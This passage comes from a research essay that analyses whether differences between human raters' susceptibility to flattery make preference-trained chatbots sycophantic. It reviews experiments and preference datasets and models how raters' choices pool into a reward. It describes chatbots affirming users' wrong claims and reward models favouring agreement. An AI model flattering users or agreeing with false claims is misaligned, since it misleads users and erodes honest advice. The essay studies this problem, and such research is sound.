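| Imagined quarrel, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

These effects are moderate. In the live chat experiment, quality ratings were about 9 per cent higher for the affirming chatbot than for the disapproving one, so people must have given even the disapproving chatbot about 5 out of 7. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If you picked one participant at random from each group, the one with the affirming chatbot would give the higher rating only about 59 per cent of the time.

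The researchers also asked participants about their age, gender, race, attitudes towards AI and use of AI, and gave them a short questionnaire on the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, including agreeableness. Gender, AI use and agreeableness were related to how people rated the chatbots overall, but none of the traits significantly changed how much better people rated the affirming answers.

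Overall differences in how generously people rate hardly matter for preference training, because a rater who is generous to every answer favors neither when choosing between two. Only a moderator, meaning a trait that changes how much agreement affects a person's rating, could make some raters more likely than others to choose the agreeing answer when only one of the two agrees with the user.

Cheng and colleagues did find moderators for a different outcome, how strongly participants believed they had been in the right. Affirmation strengthened this belief more in people with positive attitudes towards AI (in the first experiment) and in people who considered the adviser objective (in the second). It isn't clear that either is a lasting characteristic. Participants could only judge the adviser's objectivity after reading its answer, and the answer may have seemed objective because it took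 their side. They also completed the questionnaire about AI afterwards, so a pleasant experience could have improved the attitudes they reported.

Being persuaded by an affirming answer is also different from preferring it. Someone might come away more convinced that they were right but still give the answer a mediocre rating, and raters' choices record only the preference.

### What the missing moderators can rule out

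Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. Their results are consistent with that, but also with large differences between people. Each participant saw only one version of the chatbot, so nobody knows how they would have rated the other. The researchers can compare average effects between groups, such as men and women, but only for traits they measured.

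Even for those traits, moderators are much harder to detect than average effects. In the live chat experiment, the average increase in quality was 0.46 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.10. If a trait split the 800 participants into equal halves, the estimate for each half would have a standard error of about 0.14, because it would be based on half as many people. Researchers test for a moderator by subtracting one estimate from the other, and the difference contains the chance errors of both. Its standard error would be about 0.20, twice that of the average effect.

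The table below applies this to a few hypothetical cases. In each, the average increase is still 0.46 points, but half of the participants are more susceptible than the other half. The last column gives the experiment's statistical power, the chance that it would detect this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

| Increase in the more susceptible half | Increase in the less susceptible half | Difference | Chance of detecting it |
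|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | Over 99% |
| 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 64% |
| 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 23% |

The experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference between women and men if the effect had occurred in only one sex. But if one half of the participants were three times as susceptible as the other, it would have missed the difference about a third of the time. Detecting the smallest difference in the table with 80 per cent power would take about 4,300 participants, compared with about 300 for the average effect.

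The true chances are probably lower than these. The researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests they ran, which makes each test harder to pass. Their questionnaire also measured each of five personality traits with only two questions, which gives a rough measure of how agreeable someone is. Errors in measuring a trait usually make it look less important than it is.

The researchers also did not choose their sample sizes to detect moderators. Cheng and colleagues aimed for samples that could detect an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. By the usual formula, two groups of 400 have 80 per cent power only for effects of at least 0.2 standard deviations, and a moderator's effect would have to be even larger to be detected with the same power.

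A small but very susceptible minority would be even harder to find. Suppose affirmation raised the ratings of one person in 50 by 3 points and everyone else's by 0.41. The average increase would still be 0.46. The live chat experiment would include about 16 of these very susceptible people, and only eight of them would have talked to the affirming chatbot. They would go unnoticed unless the questionnaire happened to measure whatever made them different. This is a serious gap in the evidence on whether a few raters pull models towards sycophancy.

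### Fewer moderators than expected in longer studies

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, also looked for moderators. They specified most of the candidates before collecting the data, which makes their results more informative than a search through every available trait. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot received higher ratings for emotional support and for making people feel validated, and these effects didn't depend on how often people used AI.

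Another study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. Compared with people who talked to the neutral chatbot, those who talked to the sycophantic one became more inclined to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family. Agreeableness, prior trust in AI advice and the strength of people's social networks made no significant difference to this or to any other main outcome.

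This study had the same problem with power. The effect on where people sought advice was 0.19 standard deviations, and each of the four groups had about 340 people. By the same rough calculation as before, the effect would have to differ by about 0.43 standard deviations between two halves of the sample, more than twice the average effect, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The study gives some reason to doubt that loneliness or agreeableness is the main source of susceptibility, but it could easily have missed smaller differences. Its main outcomes also concerned people's relationships and views of themselves, which involve a different kind of judgment from choosing between two answers.

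### A divided choice between three chatbots

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues gave participants a task closer to a rater's. They asked 500 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on and to have a short conversation with each of three chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the user's views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned the user's reasoning. The chatbots had neutral labels and appeared in random order. When participants chose the one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance.

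People gave different reasons depending on which chatbot they picked. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say that it was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. All three groups were about equally likely to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice.

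Each person chose only once, so the result can't show whether people have a lasting preference for understanding or objectivity, or one that changes from one conversation to the next. The 54.6 per cent who chose the sycophantic chatbot could reflect anything between two extremes. At one, 54.6 per cent of people would always choose it and the others never would. At the other, everyone would have the same 54.6 per cent chance of choosing it each time, depending on their mood, their problem and how the conversation went.

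A second round would help to tell these possibilities apart. If there were two fixed types, everyone who chose the sycophantic chatbot the first time would choose it again, whereas only 54.6 per cent would if everyone had the same chance of choosing it. Many possibilities lie in between. For example, if half of people chose the sycophantic chatbot 75 per cent of the time and the other half 34 per cent, susceptibility would differ greatly, but only about 62 per cent of the people who chose it once would choose it again. Researchers would need many participants, or several rounds, to distinguish that from everyone having the same chance.

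The reasons participants gave don't settle the matter either, because they gave them after choosing. It's unsurprising that those who picked the challenging chatbot valued objectivity. The same person might want sympathy after a breakup and criticism before a job interview. The result held across the topics participants chose, but each participant discussed only one topic, and only once.

Nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't simply take their side, so a preference for affirmation is far from universal, even in a single sitting. Raters who behaved like this would often disagree with one another, whether or not any of them had a stable preference.

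### When people prefer less sycophancy

In one large experiment, extra sycophancy made a chatbot slightly less popular. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and investments, what earnings to forecast for a company and how much of a small sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making some of the decisions, they talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. Its instructions either made it resemble an ordinary commercial chatbot or had it help them feel confident in their leaning.

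People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, although this result was only marginally significant. The differences are tiny, and the experiment could detect them only because it included about 10,000 conversations. The choice of model made a bigger difference, with participants rating the newer GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

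This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the experiments addressed different questions. The table compares them with Ibrahim's choice study and three experiments from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

| Experiments | What people discussed | The less sycophantic chatbot | Which chatbot people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
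| Cheng and colleagues | A quarrel | Told users they were in the wrong | The affirming one |
| Rathje and colleagues | Divisive political issues | Challenged users' beliefs | The affirming one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | Stayed neutral or challenged users | The affirming one, by a small majority |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Already tended to agree with users | The less sycophantic one, by a very small margin |

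Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different comparison chatbots. The first two sets of experiments compared chatbots that affirmed people with ones that opposed them, and people may have disliked opposition as much as they enjoyed affirmation. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62 per cent of its arguments supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users more than it criticised them in all 30 tasks. The other version raised the share of supporting arguments to 77 per cent. The two results are consistent if people like a fair amount of agreement but get little from more.

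The subject matter may also affect how people react. Many of the economic tasks paid a bonus for a good decision, so one-sided advice could cost people money. In a quarrel, the main thing at stake is often how people see themselves. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, people rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support but not for information. Emotional support would matter less to someone estimating a tax bill.

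Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants and found a similar division in the last one, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. To separate validation from one-sided facts, they had some chatbots give facts about a political issue and others only validate or disagree with the user. Validation made sycophantic chatbots enjoyable, but the one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme. So the people who most enjoy a sycophantic chatbot may not be the ones whose opinions it changes most.

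To find out whether the comparison or the subject matters more, researchers would have to test the same chatbots on both quarrels and economic decisions. The comparison seems the more likely explanation, because users have much less reason to prefer one chatbot over another when both agree with them than when one agrees and the other condemns them.

### Frequent users

People who use AI a lot may provide more of the feedback, so it would be a particular concern if they were especially susceptible to flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that they are. People who used AI tools at least weekly rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than others did, but these differences reflect how much they liked the conversations in general.

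The experiment tested susceptibility through people's decisions. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made quite different choices. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought their choices closer together, even though it mostly supported what each person already thought. This effect was larger for weekly users than for others. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who know chatbots well expect them to be agreeable and allow for it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices were about as far apart as with no chatbot.

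This isn't quite the kind of susceptibility that matters to preference training. A frequent user might discount a chatbot's agreement when deciding how to invest but still give it a thumbs-up for being encouraging. The result also doesn't contradict the finding by Cheng and colleagues that affirmation was more persuasive to people with positive attitudes towards AI, because someone can use a chatbot every day at work without thinking highly of it.

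### Different kinds and amounts of flattery

People also react differently to different kinds of sycophancy, which makes a single trait of susceptibility less plausible. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang had people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, which either shifted their opinions towards the user's or didn't, and either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), a chatbot that both changed its opinion and paid compliments made people sceptical, but people often considered it more authentic when it changed its opinion in a neutral tone.

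Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same thing. Sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the chatbot's integrity, but less so when the answers had a warm, human-like tone. Someone who dislikes gushing compliments may therefore still reward a chatbot for quietly agreeing with them.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied how people perceive sycophancy when they read a chatbot's conversation with somebody else, as paid annotators often do. Across three samples totalling 877 participants, they identified three components of perceived sycophancy. People thought well of chatbots that seemed excited about the conversation and badly of those that seemed obsequious, for instance because they flattered too much or were too eager to please. Reactions to the third component, uncritical agreement, were mixed. The components were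 only weakly to moderately related, so a chatbot could score high on one and low on another.

If people like some sycophancy but not too much, they may differ mainly in how much they want. Experiments that compare affirmation with condemnation would then find that most people prefer affirmation, because even those who want only a little of it would choose it over condemnation. The differences would appear when both chatbots are fairly agreeable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, for example, half of the participants could have rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.40 points more useful and the other half 0.54 points less useful. The average would still be a drop of 0.07 points, which looks like near indifference.

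Conlon and Schwardmann collected data that could test this, because each participant talked to each version of the chatbot three or four times. Researchers could check whether the people who preferred the more sycophantic version in some tasks also preferred it in others. But the published standard errors imply that one person's ratings varied by about 0.8 points from one conversation to the next. With so few conversations, an estimate of one person's preference between the versions would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, roughly ten times the average difference. That is far too imprecise to identify which individuals are susceptible. With 1,510 participants, the data could still be enough to estimate how widely people differ, if those differences are much larger than the average effect.

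## What raters reward in preference datasets

The chatbot experiments measured how people react to sycophancy, but models are trained on the choices raters make in preference datasets. The second link in the hypothesis is that if some raters are much more susceptible to flattery than others, their recorded choices should differ too. But most of the evidence is about how much raters prefer agreement on average.

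### The original evidence

The claim that preference data rewards sycophancy rests largely on Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of HH-RLHF that concerns helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature took the value +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

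P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here each φ is the value of a feature and each α is the weight the regression estimates for it. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference between two scores. A positive weight means raters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature when the other features were equal.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Even the strongest features raised an answer's probability of being chosen only from 50 to about 56 per cent. That is about 0.24 in log-odds, compared with 1.10 in the Moon caption example, where three-quarters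 of raters chose the agreeing answer. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

The high ranking of agreement needs some care because it compares the sum of two effects with single effects. Sharma and colleagues added the effect of agreeing with beliefs the user had stated to the effect of agreeing with beliefs the user had implied, because the regression could not separate them reliably. The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so raters who rewarded agreement only with users who were right could still have produced a positive weight.

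In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to two truthful answers, one that only denied the claim and one that also explained the mistake.

The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the agreeing answer above the bare denial 95 per cent of the time. This comparison heavily favoured the agreeing answer, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts, while the denial was a single unhelpful sentence. The full explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time.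 Not all of this reflects human preferences, since the reward model was trained on AI judgments of harmlessness as well as human judgments of helpfulness.

Five crowdworkers also judged each agreeing answer against the full explanation. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had no internet access to check the facts, so some may have believed the wrong answer. The effect of difficulty also suggests this, because raters are less likely to recognize a harder misconception as false. A pure taste for agreement would not depend much on difficulty, since the agreeing answer agrees just as completely with an easy misconception as with a hard one.

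### Agreement with users who are right and wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to separate deserved from undeserved agreement, using a language model as the grader. The grader first labels each claim a user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It flags inappropriate agreement when the answer doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback when the answer strongly challenges a valid claim.

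They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which annotators in five countries choose the best of four answers. They split each four-way choice into three pairs, comparing the chosen answer with each of the others.

Their main measure, the agreeability gap, is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the rater chose the more agreeable answer.

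| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their figures for HH-RLHF are nevertheless close to those Sharma and colleagues reported earlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when one answer was more agreeable, raters chose it 59 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest features raised an answer's chance of being chosen to about 56 per cent, with other features held constant. The match is only rough because the two studies measured agreement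 differently and used different samples. The two groups of researchers disagree more about whether the preference is a fault than about how large it is.

That depends on which claims raters want answers to agree with. The next table gives the agreeability gap for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
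| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid claims, as a developer would want. The datasets differ most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with these claims, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it.

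Some of these categories may be small, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues include any with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them tied, the margin of error would be about 14 points in either direction. The gap of 23.4 points would still be clearly above zero, but distinguishing the gap of −2.3 points from zero would take roughly 3,000 independent pairs. It is therefore safer to read the −2.3 gap as no preference than as a preference for being corrected.

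The same pool of Community Alignment annotators could appear to favor or resist agreement, depending on the subject. Among annotators in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims (375 pairs) and −14.2 points for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities (267 pairs).

### Unwarranted agreement and unwarranted pushback

Counting only answers that the grader flagged makes the preference for sycophancy look even smaller. In at least 80 per cent of pairs in every dataset, the grader gave both answers the same flag for inappropriate agreement. The table shows how raters chose when only one of the two answers had a given flag.

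| Dataset | Chose the answer with inappropriate agreement | Chose the answer with inappropriate pushback |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

In Chatbot Arena, voters were only slightly more likely than not to choose answers that wrongly agreed with the user, but they rejected ones that wrongly challenged the user about three times in four. Raters are right to dislike an answer that contradicts a true statement. But a reward model that cannot reliably tell true claims from false ones may learn from these choices that challenging a user is bad in general, so sycophancy could arise even if no rater were susceptible to flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar worry about datasets with many valid claims, where raters can reward agreement for good reasons and the model can still learn a broad link between agreement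 and reward.

Raters' preferences also varied with how open the user seemed to criticism. When a user had made a valid claim and seemed defensive or eager for validation, the gap in Chatbot Arena was +21.8 points, compared with +13.4 when the user invited criticism. For invalid claims by users who invited criticism, it was −3.5. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so this comparison is the closest these figures come to describing the rater. People who sounded as though they wanted validation were more likely to reward it. However, the label describes one conversation, and the same person may be more open to criticism on another topic.

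The effect of stakes was inconsistent. The gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena when wrongly agreeing with a claim could do serious harm rather than little harm, but it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. It is not obvious why the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF would become more careful when more was at stake while the public in Chatbot Arena became less careful.

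All these figures depend on the grader. It matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 examples, and experts' labels on 93 per cent of another 99. But when it and two other language models judged which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether they were equal, any two of the three gave the same verdict only 54 to 61 per cent of the time. Random errors of this kind make chosen and rejected answers look more alike, so the true preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than measured. All three graders found positive gaps in all three datasets, with the smallest in Community Alignment, but they disagreed on whether HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena had the largest.

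### Why the datasets cannot be compared as groups of people

Some of the difference between Community Alignment's annotators and the others comes from the answers they had to choose between, so it is not all evidence that they are less susceptible. In 70 per cent of pairs the two answers were equally agreeable, so the rater could not favour agreement. If these annotators had chosen the more agreeable answer in 59 per cent of the remaining pairs, as raters did in HH-RLHF, the gap would have been only about 5.3 points. More than half of the difference between the gaps of 10.6 and 1.5 points therefore comes from the number of ties.

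The ties probably reflect how the developers produced the answers. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) asked a single model to write several responses representing diverse values. These responses may therefore differ in how religious or individualistic they are but agree with the user to the same extent.

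The rest of the difference, between 59 and 52 per cent, need not come from the raters' characters either. The raters had different instructions and working conditions. Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment's annotators were trained, given attention tests and paid 28 to 90 dollars an hour. In 44 per cent of comparisons, the annotators also explained their choice in writing, and other people audited the explanations. Having to justify a choice may discourage people from picking an answer just because it is pleasant.

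The prompts also differ. Among examples with claims, 37 per cent of those from Community Alignment involved the user's view of themselves, compared with 13 per cent in HH-RLHF and 10 per cent in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to criticism. Differences like these can make the overall agreeability gap vary between datasets even if the raters are identical. Suppose raters in every dataset have an agreeability gap of 20 points with defensive users and 5 points with open ones. A dataset with 60 per cent defensive users would show an overall gap of 14 points, and one with 20 per cent would show 8.

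Bhattacharjee and colleagues could rule out language as an explanation. Most of Community Alignment is not in English, but the gap in its English portion was just +0.7 points. The other explanations have not been separated from one another. Even if someone separated them and showed that one pool of raters liked agreement more than another, that would still be a difference between averages, not between individuals.

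### Judging answers to one's own prompt

When raters judge answers to their own prompts, any flattery is aimed at them, and people are usually easier to sway with flattery when they are its target than when they are onlookers. Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic rewards and models than using independent raters.

Their argument depends on what they call self-agreement, a rater's tendency to choose the answer that matches their own belief. Someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception usually believes it, while an independent rater believes it only if the misconception is common.

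Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer in 80 per cent of mixed pairs, and everyone else chooses it in 20 per cent. If prompt writers who hold the misconception label their own pairs, the agreeing answer wins 80 per cent of the time. If independent raters label them instead, and one in ten shares the misconception, it wins 26 per cent of the time. The log-odds of the agreeing answer winning are about 1.4 in the first case and −1.0 in the second, so changing who labels the pairs reverses the direction of the reward gap. If six in ten independent raters shared the misconception, the agreeing answer would still win 56 per cent of the time.

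Nobody in this example is susceptible to flattery, so even if the conjecture is correct, that alone would not show that raters enjoy flattery or that some enjoy it more than others.

Authors may not be worse judges overall. Someone with a real decision to make has more reason to want the truth than an annotator who will never meet the user. An independent rater might also choose the agreeing answer out of kindness to the user, and separating the author and rater roles would not prevent that.

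Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture. They score prepared answers with publicly available reward models and do not compare ways of collecting labels. No one else seems to have tested the conjecture directly either.

The figures by dataset are only weak evidence. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was far larger in Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, than in HH-RLHF, where, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, crowdworkers play the part of the user. That fits the conjecture, but the order reversed for invalid claims by users who invited criticism, with a gap of −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena and +6.7 in HH-RLHF.

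Community Alignment falls on both sides, because its annotators worked from some prompts that the researchers had written and others that they wrote themselves. They always wrote the user's messages after the first turn. Comparing the same person's choices on the two types of prompt would be a better test than comparing datasets, although people's own prompts are probably about different subjects from the prepared ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not break down the gaps they report by type of prompt.

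In a cleaner experiment, people who believe a fixed set of false claims and people who don't would rate the same answers to those claims. Half of each group would see the claims presented as their own, and half as a stranger's. If believers favoured agreement equally in both cases, self-agreement would explain the bias. If they favoured it more when the answers were addressed to them, flattery would be the better explanation.

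### Differences between raters in the same dataset

To find out whether some raters reward agreement more than others, researchers need to know who made each choice. The public version of HH-RLHF does not identify the raters. Its 169,352 comparisons came from only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each, so a few unusual raters could have noticeably influenced the data without anyone outside Anthropic being able to tell.

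Two other datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, do identify raters. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers to their own messages. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Records who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
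| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In PRISM, a rater who often picks answers that agree with them may just have asked different questions or received different answers from other raters. The shared prompts in Community Alignment are especially useful because they rule out both explanations when ten people disagree about the same four answers to the same prompt.

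People disagree about values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, asking each to choose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Some answers leaned towards religious and traditional values and others towards secular ones, or emphasised either self-expression or security. Within every country, people's average choices ranged widely. Some of that range must be chance, since each person's score on either scale came from about seven prompts, but the survey still gives good reason to think that raters are not interchangeable.

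Differences in raters' values can be hard to distinguish from differences in their susceptibility to flattery. A religious annotator who writes about a bereavement might choose the answer that mentions the comfort of faith. Because the annotator is both user and rater, this can look like a preference for being agreed with. But the same person might be happy for a model to correct their arithmetic.

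Zhang and colleagues also show that a dataset can easily hide differences between raters. When they sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed the value of security. People who wanted such an answer had no way to show it. The same must be true of agreement with the user. If all four answers accept the user's premise, a rater who dislikes sycophancy and one who likes it may choose the same answer. Asking the model for answers that express diverse values made Community Alignment better at revealing differences in values, but a dataset meant to reveal susceptibility to flattery would need answers that differ in how much they agree with the user.

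Even when a dataset identifies its raters, it contains little evidence about any one of them. Only about a fifth of the Community Alignment examples that Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled contained a claim by the user. At that rate, a typical annotator with 67 choices would have made about 15 in response to a claim, and fewer in response to a false one. If every annotator made 20 choices between agreement and correction, with the same 60 per cent chance of choosing agreement each time, their observed rates would still range from about 40 to 80 per cent. Ranking them by these rates would make some look highly susceptible and others immune, even though they did not differ in susceptibility.

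*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often represent no real preference, and that researchers should distinguish people who disagree from people who have no view. An annotator who is tired or indifferent and chooses almost at random will pick the agreeing response in about half of mixed pairs, and so would look susceptible to flattery compared with colleagues who reliably choose corrections.

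The closest study to a rater-level analysis is *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), who examined PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained small reward models on 25 different subsets of each dataset, leaving out some users entirely each time, and compared how well the models predicted a choice when it was in the training data and when it was not. They then looked at whether features of the answers and the users, including three measures of sycophancy, explained the models' success.

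Together, the sycophancy measures explained very little. The exception was whether an answer accepted the user's framing without question. When a rater chose an answer that did this over one that didn't, the reward models predicted the choice noticeably worse unless it was in their training data. Apparently the models had not learned to predict such choices from those of other users, which would be surprising if nearly all raters strongly preferred to have their framing accepted.

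It would be less surprising if only some raters did, but Verhoeven and colleagues give no estimates for individual raters that could confirm this. They report that their measure of memorisation varied much more among a single user's choices than between users. This doesn't support the idea of a distinct group of raters, although it covers all choices, not just those about framing. The study also explains how well reward models predict choices, not how much raters like sycophancy. A feature that raters mildly and consistently liked might make little difference to the models' accuracy.

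They also found that, in Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. These people did not differ from the rest in their command of English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the organisers had arranged to include more people with less education. The difference could come from education or from something else about the second wave. If a researcher found that this group rewarded agreement more often, the same two explanations would be possible.

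None of these studies measured raters' susceptibility to flattery and compared it with their labels. The labels don't record why someone chose an agreeing answer, so researchers would need to measure susceptibility separately. For instance, they could have raters talk to affirming and challenging chatbots several times before labelling. If the raters who responded most to affirmation also chose agreeing answers more often on shared prompts, that would be the first direct evidence that differences in susceptibility affect the training data.

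## How the choices of differing raters become one reward

We can study the third link in the hypothesis without better measurements of raters, because we can calculate the reward that any given set of differences between raters would produce. A few very susceptible raters influence a pooled reward less than the strength of their preferences suggests.

### From many raters to one reward gap

For a single mixed pair, such as the two captions for the holiday photograph, let s be the log-odds that a particular rater chooses the agreeing answer. A rater with s = 0 chooses it half the time, one with s = 2 chooses it 88 per cent of the time, and one with s = −2 chooses it 12 per cent of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to one person, with s as the difference between that person's scores for the two answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) starts from the same model of how raters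 choose.

The reward model never receives anyone's s. If every rater labels equally often, the share of choices that go to the agreeing answer is the average of the raters' probabilities:

P = average of σ(s)

Fitting the pooled reward converts that share back into a difference in score:

pooled reward gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

Because σ is nonlinear, the result generally differs from the average of s. The table shows four hypothetical pools of raters.

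| Pool of raters | Average s | Choices for the agreeing answer | Pooled reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.2 | 0.20 | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Half at 2.2, half at −1.8 | 0.20 | 52.1% | 0.08 |
| 20% at 3, 80% at −0.5 | 0.20 | 49.3% | −0.03 |
| 80% at 0.5, 20% at −3 | −0.20 | 50.7% | 0.03 |

The first three pools have the same average taste for agreement, but the gap shrinks when raters differ symmetrically and becomes slightly negative when that taste is concentrated in a fifth of them. The last pool is the mirror image of the third, with a negative average but a reward that slightly favours agreement, because a mildly flattered majority outvotes a minority that strongly dislikes being agreed with when wrong.

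So differences between raters do not by themselves tilt the reward towards agreement. If the average s is zero and raters differ symmetrically around it, the gap is exactly zero however much they differ. Symmetric differences around a positive average weaken the tilt but can't reverse it. Lopsided differences can push the gap towards agreement only when the extreme raters are those who dislike agreement, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis proposes.

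These log-odds reflect more than susceptibility. A rater who knows that the wall is invisible from the Moon might have an s of −0.5, but would have an s of −2 if they didn't like being agreed with. That rater is susceptible even though they usually choose the correction. Another rater may have a high s simply because they believe the false claim. Differences in susceptibility and differences in belief affect the pooled reward in the same way.

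### Why extreme raters count for less

In the third pool, the susceptible raters already choose the agreeing answer 95 per cent of the time. If they always chose it, their s would be infinite, and so would the pool's average s. But the agreeing answer would still get only 50.2 per cent of the choices, for a gap of 0.01, because each choice counts once, however strongly the rater feels about it.

Whether these raters "drive" sycophancy depends on what the pool is compared with. If they resembled their colleagues, everyone would have an s of −0.5 and the gap would also be −0.5. They raise the gap to −0.03, so they do shift the reward towards agreement. But they do so by raising the average s. If every rater had that same average s, the gap would be 0.20 and the reward would favour agreement more.

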